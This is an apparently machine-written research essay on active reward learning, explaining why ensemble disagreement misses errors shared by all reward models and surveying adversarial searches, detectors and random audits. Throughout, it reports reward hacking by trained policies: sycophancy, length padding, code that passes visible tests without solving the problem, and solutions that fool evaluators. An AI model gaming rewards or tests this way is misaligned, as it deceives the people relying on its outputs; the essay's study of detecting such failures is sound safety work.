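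Even a new policy may not expose a reward model's errors if it stays close to behavior the model has already seen. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Bıyık compared five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, with 60 targeted labels per task. Some reward models predicted preferences better than others, but the policies trained on them all performed about equally well, and close to a policy trained on the true reward. Those policies learned entirely from existing recordings, so they had little chance to discover something like the spinning arm. The policy comparison also didn't include random labels, so we can't tell from it whether targeting made any difference.

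Nearly all the labels in these policy experiments came from programs or other models. When Zhou and Bıyık used crowdsourced human labels to train reward models, targeting didn't beat random selection for any of their five methods. They suspect the labelers had different preferences, which their models could not represent.

Chen and colleagues avoided several of these problems by planting a known cue and training a new policy on each finished reward model. Reddy and colleagues' work on navigation agents is also relevant, but they synthesized their queries instead of selecting them from a fixed pool. Chen and colleagues tried larger label budgets for random selection but not for information gain, so their results can't show whether targeted labels would eventually lead to fewer failures than random ones or only reach the same failure rate with fewer labels.

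## What does disagreement miss when all the models share an error?

Disagreement misses any error that every ensemble member makes in the same direction. If five reward models overrate long answers by the same amount, their predictions on a comparison match, and a rule that selects for disagreement skips it. Adding models helps only if they make different mistakes, and recent measurements show that language models share many of their mistakes even when different companies trained them.

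### Why a shared error leaves no trace

Take a single comparison between two answers. Each reward model predicts how much better one answer is than the other, and the prediction of member i is off by

eᵢ = b + uᵢ

Here b is the shared error, which is the same for every member. The uᵢ are independent errors that average zero and have variance v. The ensemble's prediction is the average over its K members. Averaging divides the variance of the independent errors by K but leaves b untouched, so the expected squared error of the ensemble is

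b² + v/K

Disagreement is the variance of the members' predictions around their average. The shared error b is in every prediction and in the average, so it cancels when the average is subtracted. With the usual sample variance formula, which divides by K − 1, the expected disagreement is v.

Suppose an ensemble of five reward models is used to decide which of two comparisons to label first. The first comparison is between a short accurate answer and a long wrong one, and every model overrates the long answer by about 2. The second is between two jokes, where the models have no shared error but their predictions vary a lot.

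| Comparison | b | v | Typical error, √(b² + v/5) | Typical spread, √v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short accurate answer against long wrong answer | 2 | 0.04 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Two jokes | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 1 |

The ensemble's error on the long wrong answer is more than four times its error on the jokes, but the jokes have five times the spread, so targeting selects the jokes for labeling. If the short answer is truly better by 1, the ensemble scores the long one higher by about 1 and predicts that 73% of people will pick it. With 100 members instead of five, the error on the jokes would fall to 0.1, while the error on the long answer would still be 2.0. Targeting therefore uses the label on an error that a larger ensemble would have reduced without it.

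*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that nothing computed from the models' scores alone can reveal a shared error that varies from answer to answer, so a better formula for disagreement would not help. If five models all score an answer at about 3, its true quality could be 3 with no shared error, or 1 with a shared error of 2. The scores would be identical in both cases, and telling them apart takes outside information, such as a human label. Disagreement would still be a good guide if the models tended to disagree more on comparisons with large shared errors, but Gleave and Irving found only a weak correlation between disagreement and error, at best 0.36, which gives little reason to expect that.

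Optimization makes the problem worse. Afrin and Shihab analyze a system that generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest average score, which tends to be one whose shared error is large and positive. If the shared errors follow a normal distribution, the largest is typically about two standard deviations above the mean among 32 answers and about three among 1,000. An error that is rare in the candidate pool can therefore be common in a policy's output.

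Comparing two answers removes some shared errors. If all the models overrate every answer to a question by 2, the difference between any two of those answers' scores is still right. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, measured a similar effect with six language models that simulated survey respondents in 12 countries. All six models shared about 58% of the variance in their errors. But 65% of that shared variance was the same in every country, so it canceled when Zerhoudi compared two countries. Disagreement was correspondingly better at detecting bad estimates of differences between countries. The models disagreed more on a bad estimate of a difference than on a good one 87% of the time, against 71% for estimates about a single country.

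Zerhoudi also used human answers from seven of the countries to estimate the constant part of the shared error, then subtracted it from the estimates for the other five. This cut the average error by a third, from 0.194 to 0.129. Every model received the same correction, so their disagreement didn't change and could not have revealed this part of the error.

A preference for length doesn't cancel this way, because it raises the longer answer's score more than the shorter one's. Most of the errors that matter for reward misgeneralization are of this kind.

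### Where shared errors come from

Ensemble members usually start from the same pretrained model, so they begin with the same associations. They also learn from the same preference data. Giving each member a different random sample of the labels changes the noise it fits, but a feature that predicts the label throughout the data will predict it in every sample.

Some shared errors come from the labelers. If people tend to pick the more confident-sounding answer without checking it, the models in an ensemble that fits their choices perfectly will all score confident-sounding answers higher.

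Ensemble members share even more when they are small scoring networks, or heads, on top of one frozen language model, as in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. The frozen model turns each answer into a list of numbers, which is the heads' only input. If those numbers are nearly the same for a correct proof and a copy with one wrong sign, every head has to give the two proofs nearly the same score. The heads then agree that either proof is about equally likely to be preferred. Adding more heads wouldn't help, because they would receive the same numbers.

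Heads on a shared model can still be useful. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three linear heads on one reward model reduced *overoptimization*, in which a policy's true reward falls while its predicted reward keeps rising. But the reward model and the larger model that stood in for the true reward both came from the OPT family of language models, so the evaluation may have missed errors common to the whole family.

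### Five separate pretraining runs

Gleave and Irving had suspected that shared pretraining made their ensemble members too similar. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) tested this by pretraining five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes. The five models at each size differed only in random seed, which set their starting weights and which part of the pretraining text they saw. Eisenstein and colleagues then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per size and task. The models are small and old by current standards, but few later experiments have isolated the effect of pretraining this cleanly.

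On familiar data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. For the largest models on Reddit summaries, accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed much more on outputs selected for a high score. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its picks an average score of 2.88. Reward models from the same pretraining run gave those summaries 2.63, and reward models from other runs gave them 2.35. Comparing models from the same run therefore revealed just under half as much overestimation as comparing models from different runs, and less than a third as much at the two smaller sizes.

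Eisenstein and colleagues built some ensembles of five reward models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning seed, and others of five models from different pretraining runs. Each ensemble used its average score to pick the top output from 64 summaries or 32 assistant answers. The table shows how often a much larger reward model preferred that output to an ordinary one.

| Task and reward model size | Single reward model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
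|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant answers, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant answers, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant answers, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Separate pretraining was better in every row, though by only one to four points. Reinforcement learning put more pressure on the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues lowered the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, from 0.03 to 0.01. With 770-million-parameter reward models, the larger model's score for the summaries fell from 1.66 to 1.56 with different fine-tuning seeds, but rose from 1.85 to 2.04 with different pretraining seeds. With the smallest reward models, it fell from −0.46 to −1.31 with different fine-tuning seeds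 and from −0.34 to −0.82 with different pretraining seeds. Diverse pretraining let the policy improve more before it began to exploit errors, but didn't remove the errors.

Several reward hacks survived even with separately pretrained members:

- The assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage copied from the post also doubled.
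- When the reward was for factual consistency, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

The ensemble led to much the same behavior as the individual reward models. In the Reddit data, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, but optimization made the difference large. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs but poorly far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

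Suppose three reward models share the error of rewarding length, adding 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 points for every extra sentence. When one answer is a sentence longer, they predict that 62% to 67% of people will prefer it. When it is ten sentences longer, they predict 99.3% to 99.9%. The predicted preferences are closer together in the second case, even though the scores are further apart. A rule that chooses pairs to label by the variance of the predicted probabilities would therefore be less likely to choose the ten-sentence case, where the error is larger.

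Eisenstein and colleagues used ensembles to train policies and rank outputs, not to choose labels. Their results suggest that separately pretrained members would give a targeting rule more useful disagreement, but they also show that the members would still share some of the worst errors. Few developers can afford to pretrain a large language model five times for this purpose.

### A more favorable result

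In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) had reached a more optimistic conclusion with less diverse ensembles. Their five reward models shared a pretrained model and training data, and differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the true reward and supplied the labels. In some experiments, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of those labels at random to imitate human disagreement.

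One experiment compared averaging the scores of five reward models with two more cautious methods, taking the lowest score and subtracting a penalty for disagreement. When the ensemble picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, all three methods improved the final true reward over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Averaging still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy, while the cautious methods showed none with either kind of label.

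With reinforcement learning, the cautious methods needed a small drift penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimization, and this barely reduced performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which made the policy noticeably worse.

Taking the lowest score only helps when at least one member avoids the error. Its success in this experiment therefore suggests that many of the errors were not shared by every member. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, however, taking the lowest score was generally worse than the alternatives.

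The source of the labels probably explains much of the difference. Coste and colleagues' labels came from the model that defined the true reward, so any odd preference it had was correct by definition. The noise they added was random, so it didn't consistently favor long answers or lists. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and checked the policies' outputs for specific unwanted patterns. They also used a second judge, PaLM 2, which was not trained on the preference data, and it revealed more reward hacking than the judge trained on that data. An experiment can therefore miss an error common to all the reward models if its measure of success has the same error.

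### Confident and wrong

A direct way to look for the failure is to count how often a reward model's predictions are both confident and wrong. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, calls this the *confident false rate*. Each method gives every answer a score and a range around it. A prediction is confident if the ranges of the two answers don't overlap. For example, if answer A scores 3 ± 0.5 and answer B scores 1 ± 0.5, the prediction that A is better is confident, and it counts as a confident error if people preferred B. The rate is the number of these errors divided by the number of comparisons.

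*RewardUQ* tested four methods on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known preferred answers:

- an ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen language model
- an ensemble of eight adapters, small sets of added weights that modify the language model's layers
- a DPO-trained model that estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of its final representation
- a single linear head with a statistical estimate of the uncertainty in its weights

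The linear head, which isn't an ensemble, had the best combined score for accuracy and confidence in most settings, but the 20-head ensemble beat it when both were trained on the UltraFeedback dataset.

In *RewardUQ*, the starting model mattered more than the method. Some runs started from Qwen 3, a general-purpose family of language models, and others from Skywork models that had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The Skywork models made more correct predictions, including more that were confident. The difference was largest for the two methods that keep the language model frozen. With Qwen 3, those two did worse than the methods that adjust the language model.

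A better starting model should reduce the number of errors, but every head inherits the ones that remain. Larger models brought diminishing returns in the combined score, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. *RewardUQ* doesn't measure how many of the confident errors the ensemble members share.

Most of the methods in *RewardUQ* were reasonably well calibrated: predictions made with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time. But calibration is an average over many comparisons. If a model makes 1,000 predictions at 95% confidence and 50 of them are wrong, it is perfectly calibrated, even if all 50 favor a long wrong answer over a short accurate one. A policy could learn to produce those long wrong answers. *RewardUQ* did not train policies or use the uncertainty estimates to choose which comparisons to label, so it doesn't show which method would be best for targeting.

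### Can developers make the ensemble more diverse?

Developers can try to avoid shared errors by building an ensemble whose members make different mistakes. They can pretrain the members separately, train them to disagree, or combine models from different families.

Lee, Yao and Finn trained their bird classifiers to disagree. In the decomposition, this kind of training turns part of the shared error into disagreement.

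One member that disagrees may not be enough, though. All five members overrate the long wrong answer by 2, so their spread is zero if we ignore their small independent errors. If one member learns the right score, the spread rises to 0.89, which is still below the jokes' typical spread of 1. If two learn it, the spread rises to 1.10 and the comparison moves to the front of the queue. A developer who doesn't know what the misleading feature is may also lack the unlabeled examples that this kind of training needs.

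Combining model families is easier, and there is now a lot of evidence about how much it helps. Most of that evidence comes from testing models on multiple-choice questions and true-or-false claims, and those models were not trained on a common set of preference labels. Reward models trained on the same labels could well have more correlated errors.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analyzed the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random guessing would give 33%. On another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by about two to seven percentage points. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.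 Ensembles may therefore become less diverse as models improve.

Newer models still share confident errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT and Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong, and GPT-4.1 and the Claude models gave their shared wrong answers with high confidence. The sample is too small for a precise estimate.

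A standard formula converts this kind of correlation into a number of independent models. If the errors of K models have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent models. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of 12 evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. They remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would, but averaging reduces their random noise to 29% of one evaluator's. The panel looks much more certain and is almost as biased as before.

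*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent models. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.6. On preference comparisons from RewardBench, the nine were worth 2.0.

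*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied pairs of models judging whether claims are true. It used 15 open-weight models from five families, and read each model's judgment from its internal activations with a simple classifier. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

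The explanation is that two models can accept the same false claim by coincidence as well as through correlated errors. If each model accepts a share p of the false claims, the share that both accept is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose each model accepts a share p = 20% of the false claims. Two models from one family, with a correlation of 0.36, accept the same 9.8% of the false claims, while two models from different families, with a correlation of 0.26, accept the same 8.2%. If p is 15% for the pair from one family and the correlation stays at 0.36, their shared errors fall to 6.8%. A somewhat more accurate pair from one family can therefore share fewer errors than a less accurate pair from two families.

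Gorbett and colleagues also trained the two classifiers in each pair on separate halves of the data. The share of false claims that both classifiers accepted did not change. This suggests that giving ensemble members different samples of the same data does little to reduce shared errors.

These results are discouraging for averaging the models' predictions or taking a majority vote, but less so for targeting, which only needs some of the models to disagree. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. So for about 90% of the questions the vote got wrong, at least one model had given the correct answer, and a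 person could have settled the disagreement.

Kohli's results imply a similar figure. The majority vote was wrong on 280 of 1,000 items, and the models disagreed on about 250 of those. Disagreement was still a rough guide to the vote's errors, because the models disagreed on 681 items. Labeling a random contested item would have corrected the vote 37% of the time, compared with 28% for a random item from the full set. On the other 29 or so errors, all nine models gave the same wrong answer, so a rule based on their disagreement would have ranked those items last for labeling.

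## Which queries can find errors that every model makes with confidence?

Reward-maximizing queries, which show people the outputs a reward model scores highest, can find errors that every model in an ensemble makes with confidence. Random checks can find them too, if the errors are common enough in the outputs people check. Both methods can work even when the models agree, but only if the person checking can recognize the mistake.

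As the coin example showed, choosing queries only by disagreement ranks comparisons last when every model confidently makes the same error on them. Retraining may not change their rank, because the labels on disputed comparisons may contain no evidence against the error.

Sorting answers by predicted score can reveal errors that every model makes with confidence. If every model overrates a long wrong answer by 2 points, the error moves that answer toward the top of the list, where a person will see it. Such overestimates are also the errors that a policy is most likely to exploit. Good answers that every model underrates end up at the bottom, so a person has to check low-scoring answers to find them.

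### Inventing behaviors to label

Reddy and colleagues, whose trolley example showed why ordinary data may lack disambiguating cases, built a method that combines such searches. They call it ReQueST, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization. It works in four steps:

1. Record an agent acting at random, and train a simulator on the recordings to predict what follows each action.
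2. Use the simulator to invent a short behavior that serves one of four goals.
3. Ask the user to label each step of that behavior as good, unsafe or neutral, and retrain an ensemble of four reward models.
4. Repeat until the user is satisfied, then deploy an agent that plans with the simulator and the learned reward.

The invented behavior τ maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how well the behavior serves the goal, p is its probability under the simulator, and λ sets how realistic it has to be. The first goal is disagreement among the four reward models. The second is high predicted reward, which finds bad behavior that the models score as good. The third is low predicted reward, which adds unsafe behavior that ordinary data rarely contain. The last is novelty, meaning distance from everything the user has already labeled. Only the first depends on disagreement.

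The clearest test was a navigation task on a square map with a goal and a trap. In training, the agent started in the corner near the goal and rarely came near the trap. In the test, it started near the trap and had to go around it. Two baselines collected labels only on behavior that the agent produced in training. Their reward models learned nothing about the trap, and their agents had a failure rate of 75% and never completed the task. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

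The reward model also made a confident error in this task. The user's first demonstrations led up and to the right toward the goal, and the model extrapolated high reward to positions past it, much as the feeding robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth. The first reward-maximizing queries therefore landed in the far corner. After the simulated user labeled them neutral, later queries moved to the goal.

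Reddy and colleagues also tested ReQueST on handwritten digits, training on 5 to 9 and testing on 0 to 4, and on a car-racing game with no change between training and test. Across the three tasks, ReQueST's final performance was at least twice that of the baselines.

Much of this gain came from the wider pool. Compared with labeling random samples from the same generator, Reddy and colleagues found that choosing queries using the four goals made learning faster on digits and navigation, but gave a large final advantage only in car racing. When they tested the digit and navigation models without changing the environment, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse. For a developer whose pool has no disambiguating cases, adding them may matter more than the rule for choosing among them.

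### What each goal contributed

Reddy and colleagues then removed one goal at a time and kept the other three. The digit task used only disagreement and novelty, because it has no sequence of actions to score.

| Goal removed | Digits | Navigation | Car racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Worse | Worse | Less harmful than removing low reward |
| High predicted reward | Not used | No harm | Less harmful than removing low reward |
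| Low predicted reward | Not used | No harm | The most harmful removal |
| Novelty | Worse at first, better later | No harm | Less harmful than removing low reward |

Disagreement queries did better here than one might expect from the argument about confident errors. Reddy and colleagues conclude that uncertainty queries are useful where the models can estimate uncertainty accurately, as in the two simpler tasks. In car racing, the uncertainty queries showed the car slowing down at the edge of the road, while the low-reward queries showed it leaving the road as fast as possible. Such unsafe states were rare in the ordinary data, so the reward model needed the extra examples.

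The ablation is weaker evidence about which type of query corrects confident errors. In navigation, it measured the reward model's accuracy over the whole map. Uncertainty queries clustered around the edges of the goal and the trap, so they were well suited to improving that measure. Removing the high-reward queries still left the novelty queries, which went to the corners of the map and could probably correct the same false extrapolation. Each variant had only three runs.

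Novelty queries can also miss errors, because novelty depends on how a program measures distance. In the digit task, the novelty queries were far from earlier images by that measure but looked to a person like the same few digits. They helped at first and later wasted labels.

Invented queries also have to make sense to the person labeling them. In navigation, ReQueST worked only when it could place the agent anywhere on the map, even somewhere the agent couldn't have reached in one step. In car racing, realistic queries worked best. A program supplied the labels in all these experiments, so the results don't show whether people could have labeled the less realistic queries reliably.

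### ReQueST with human labelers

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated user with paid contractors. The agent had to collect three apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the simulator, but only 10 hours giving feedback. To give feedback, they watched short clips and drew a curve showing how good each moment was.

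Rahtz and colleagues left out the disagreement and novelty goals. Their first 500 clips showed random behavior. Of the next 200, half maximized the predicted reward and half minimized it. Their agent collected two apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than a standard reinforcement learning agent. Most of the remaining falls were contractors' mistakes while exploring. The standard agent collected all three apples, but fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge.

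In a second arena, the agent read its reward from the distance between two blocks. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward permanently high, and it barely did the task. Only ReQueST produced an agent that could do the task.

These results show that a reward model can work without disagreement queries, but they include no comparison with a version that used disagreement queries or one that used only random clips. Performance also leveled off at about 250 feedback curves drawn from the mixed set, so the second round may have contributed little.

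One flaw came from the labeling instructions. Rahtz and colleagues asked contractors for curves based on the distance to the nearest apple, so the ideal policy under those labels would walk up to an apple and stay there. They fixed this with a hand-written bonus for eating it. Better-chosen clips wouldn't have helped, because the contractors were labeling as instructed.

### Searching for answers that fool a reward model

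For language models, a developer can train an attacker, a policy whose only purpose is to find bad answers with high scores. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, did this with two reward models. Their method, Adv-RM, rewards the attacker for answers that the target model scores above average and the second model scores very low:

attacker's reward = R₁ − λR₂

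The attacker's reward is R₁ − λR₂, where R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is the second model's, and λ was between 8 and 12. With λ at 10, an answer that scores 2 on the target and −1 on the second model gives the attacker a reward of 12. If both models wrongly give an answer a 2, the reward is −18. The search therefore still depends on disagreement and avoids shared errors. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss bad answers that all the reward models score highly.

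Within that limit, the attack worked very well. Human judges confirmed that the attacker's answer was worse in 100% of tested pairs for one leading reward model, 83% for a second and 79% for a third. The first model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the second to answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

The attacker also made disagreement more informative. The gap between the two reward models' scores had almost no correlation with true quality among ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 among the attacker's answers. This may help explain why choosing from an existing pool by disagreement so often fails. The pool may contain few answers extreme enough for disagreement to indicate a real error.

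Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data, each paired with an ordinary answer that they assumed was better. Collecting no human labels on the new pairs saved money, but at the 79% success rate, about a fifth of them could be labeled wrong. Policies trained on the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking set in, though their best performance was only slightly higher. After two rounds, the attack stopped finding errors, but the reward models may still make errors that it could never find.

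Plain reward maximization was a less efficient attack. When Bukharin and colleagues over-optimized a policy against the target model alone, many of its answers were good apart from small quirks, such as too much formatting. Human judges found errors in 18% to 24% of the pairs. That is still a good rate for a project that pays for labels, and this search doesn't avoid errors that all the models share.

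*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) provides evidence that such a search can find these errors. In one experiment, a language model learned to solve math problems by maximizing the average approval of four evaluators (itself and three models from different families). Its accuracy rose at first, but with further training it fell while the evaluators' approval kept rising. The model had found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed even though the solutions were wrong. A person with the answer key would have caught these errors by checking the highest-scoring solutions.

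### An attacker that ignores disagreement

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the second reward model with a detector. An attacker maximizes a single reward model's score while trying to avoid detection. The detector estimates from the reward model's internal activations whether an answer is genuinely good.

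To train the detector, they needed examples of bad answers with high scores. They picked answers that scored well above the one people had preferred, and that differed from the rejected answer in another way than the preferred one did. The selection score is

(1 − C) × G

where G is the extra score relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, and C is the similarity between the two directions of change inside the reward model. If the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the attacker's 4, then G is 2. With a similarity of 0.2, the selection score is 1.6. With a similarity of 0.9, it is only 0.2, because the answer seems to be better in the way people wanted.

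During policy training, the detector reduces the reward for suspicious answers. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing visible tests without solving the problem.

| Method | Sycophancy | Answer length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
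| No defense | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the new attacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Detector | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Adv-RM and the retrained reward model use the same kind of repair, so the difference between them mostly comes from how the attacker found its examples. Searching without relying on disagreement lowered sycophancy by 4.5 points and code gaming by 4.1. Beigi and colleagues argue that Adv-RM misses these errors because its two reward models share the biases of their training data. The detector accounts for the larger part of the improvement.

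The method still depends partly on prior knowledge of the failures. Beigi and colleagues checked the detector's good examples against a measure specific to each task, which is possible only for failures that developers already know how to measure. A detector trained on either sycophancy or length worked fairly well on the other, ranking a genuine answer above a bad one 75% to 77% of the time. When either training or testing involved code gaming, the figure was only 55% to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

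A developer can also construct comparisons whose correct label is obvious. Inserting an unrelated sentence shouldn't make an answer better, so any increase in its score is an error, even if every reward model makes it. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained reward models on such insertions and on several kinds of small text edits. Inserted sentences raised the original reward model's score 2.33% of the time, and training reduced this rate to 0.03%.

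Other errors were much harder to remove. By swapping words for plausible alternatives, an attacker could still push a rejected answer above the preferred one in 97% of cases, although this now took an average of 83 edits instead of 49. Protection against one kind of attack often didn't extend to another. The policies improved modestly. A language model judge preferred those trained on the more robust reward models in 46% of comparisons and those trained on ordinary ones in 39% to 43%, with the rest tied. This approach covers only the flaws that someone thought to construct.

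### Does uncertainty appear before the mistake?

An agent that could recognize unfamiliar situations might ask for help before making a confident error. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using the same coin game as Langosco and colleagues. The coin was always at the right end of the level in training but elsewhere in the test, where the agent could ask an expert agent which move to make next.

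Trinh and colleagues tested five measures of uncertainty about the next move for deciding when an agent should ask for help. All five worked better than never asking. But the agent asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when the coin came into view. Asking at random moments worked significantly better for the same number of requests, probably because many of those requests came early enough to change the agent's route. Asking when an anomaly detector flagged an unusual scene worked only as well as asking at random.

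To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two models directly on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. The model given the game's image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The model given only the agent's internal features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, and had apparently learned to ask near ledges. The agent's features don't seem to represent the coin at all, so no uncertainty measure based on them could respond to it.

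This failure was in a single agent's policy, not in a reward model or an ensemble. The lesson probably also applies to ensembles built on one frozen model, since every member receives the same features. Better methods for deciding when to ask may also be hard to find. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 such methods in 19 environments. None was consistently best, and all fell well short of the best possible performance.

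### Random audits

Uncertainty estimates can miss errors, so checking some outputs at random, whatever the models predict, is useful. Afrin and Shihab proved that developers need outside information to detect an error the models share, and these checks provide it.

If a reward model is wrong on a share p of comparisons, the chance that n random checks find no errors is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the error rate p is 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random checks is 4.9%. Finding none therefore means, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. With no errors in 30 checks, the bound is only 9.5%, and with none in 3,000 it falls to 0.1%. At the five minutes per comparison that Gleave and Irving estimated, 300 checks take 25 hours and 3,000 take 250.

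The bound applies only to the distribution that the checks came from. Suppose 0.1% of comparisons in the original pool contain a long wrong answer that the reward model prefers. An audit of 300 comparisons has a 26% chance of including at least one. If a policy then learns to exploit the error and produces such answers 10% of the time, 30 checks of its outputs have a 96% chance of finding at least one. An audit that finds no errors in the original pool, or in one policy's outputs, therefore doesn't bound the error rate for the next policy.

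Labelers often disagree with each other, so many single labels would contradict even a perfect reward model. The simple bound still works for clear-cut errors, or when several people review each apparent error. One confirmed error in 300 checks raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%. Three examples are enough to show that a problem exists but probably too few to correct it, so a developer would still have to search for similar cases.

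Afrin and Shihab describe a related problem with measuring shared errors. Random noise in the reference labels looks exactly like an error common to all the models. Using two separate sets of reference labels solves this, because noise that is independent between the sets averages out when their results are combined. The two sets must err for different reasons, though, because extra labelers don't help if they all make the same mistake.

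That limit applies to every query in this section that relies on a person's judgment. A reward-maximizing search can show a labeler a persuasive false proof, and the labeler may then confirm its high score and strengthen the error. Rahtz and colleagues assume people can recognize unsafe states, but warn that future systems may tamper with their rewards in ways people can't recognize. Where an exact verifier exists, such as a program that checks a proof, Afrin and Shihab suggest pairing it with a separate judge.

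## Does labeling the unusual cases distort the training data?

Yes, targeting makes unusual comparisons more common among the labels than in the pool, so a model's average loss on the labels no longer estimates its average loss on the pool. Part of this distortion is useful because it can change which reward the model learns, but it can also make the model worse on ordinary comparisons. Targeted labels also tend to be wrong more often.

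### Weights that undo the targeting

Suppose the longer answer is better in 95% of the comparisons in a pool. In the other 5%, a short accurate answer should beat a long wrong one. Suppose also that uncertainty targeting raises the share of these rare cases to half of the labels. A developer can correct for this overrepresentation by weighting each label by its group's share of the pool divided by the group's share of the labels. The weights are 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for rare cases and 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for ordinary ones.

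For example, the model might learn any of three rewards. The first always prefers the longer answer, so it is wrong on every rare case and right on every ordinary one. The second judges accuracy and gets 8% of each kind wrong. The third penalizes length so heavily that it gets every rare case right but 15% of the ordinary ones wrong.

| Where the error is measured | Share of rare cases | Prefers length | Judges accuracy | Penalizes length |
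|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted labels without weights | 50% | 50% | 8% | 7.5% |
| Targeted labels with full weights | 5% (effective) | 5% | 8% | 14% |
| Outputs of a policy that has learned to pad its answers | 30% | 30% | 8% | 10.5% |

With full weights, the length reward has the lowest error, even though targeting was meant to rule it out. Without weights, the reward that penalizes length has the lowest error by a small margin, but it makes almost twice as many mistakes on ordinary comparisons as the accuracy reward. The accuracy reward has the lowest error only when rare cases make up between 8% and about 47% of the data. A partial correction would put their effective share in that range. For example, taking the square root of each weight makes it 19%.

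The share of unusual cases in the training data should match their share in the policy's future outputs. Nobody knows that share in advance because it depends on the reward model, which depends on the labels. Drawing the pool from the current policy's outputs at least roughly approximates it, which may be one reason random selection did so well in *Random Is Hard to Beat*.

### When does correcting the bias help?

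The weights in the example require knowing which comparisons are rare. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights that need only the probability with which the selection rule picks each item. With N items in the pool and M labels in total, the weight of the m-th label is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

where q is the probability of picking that item at that point. When the pool is much larger than the number of labels, v is close to 1/(Nq). An item that was ten times as likely to be picked as under random selection therefore gets a weight of about 0.1, as in the example.

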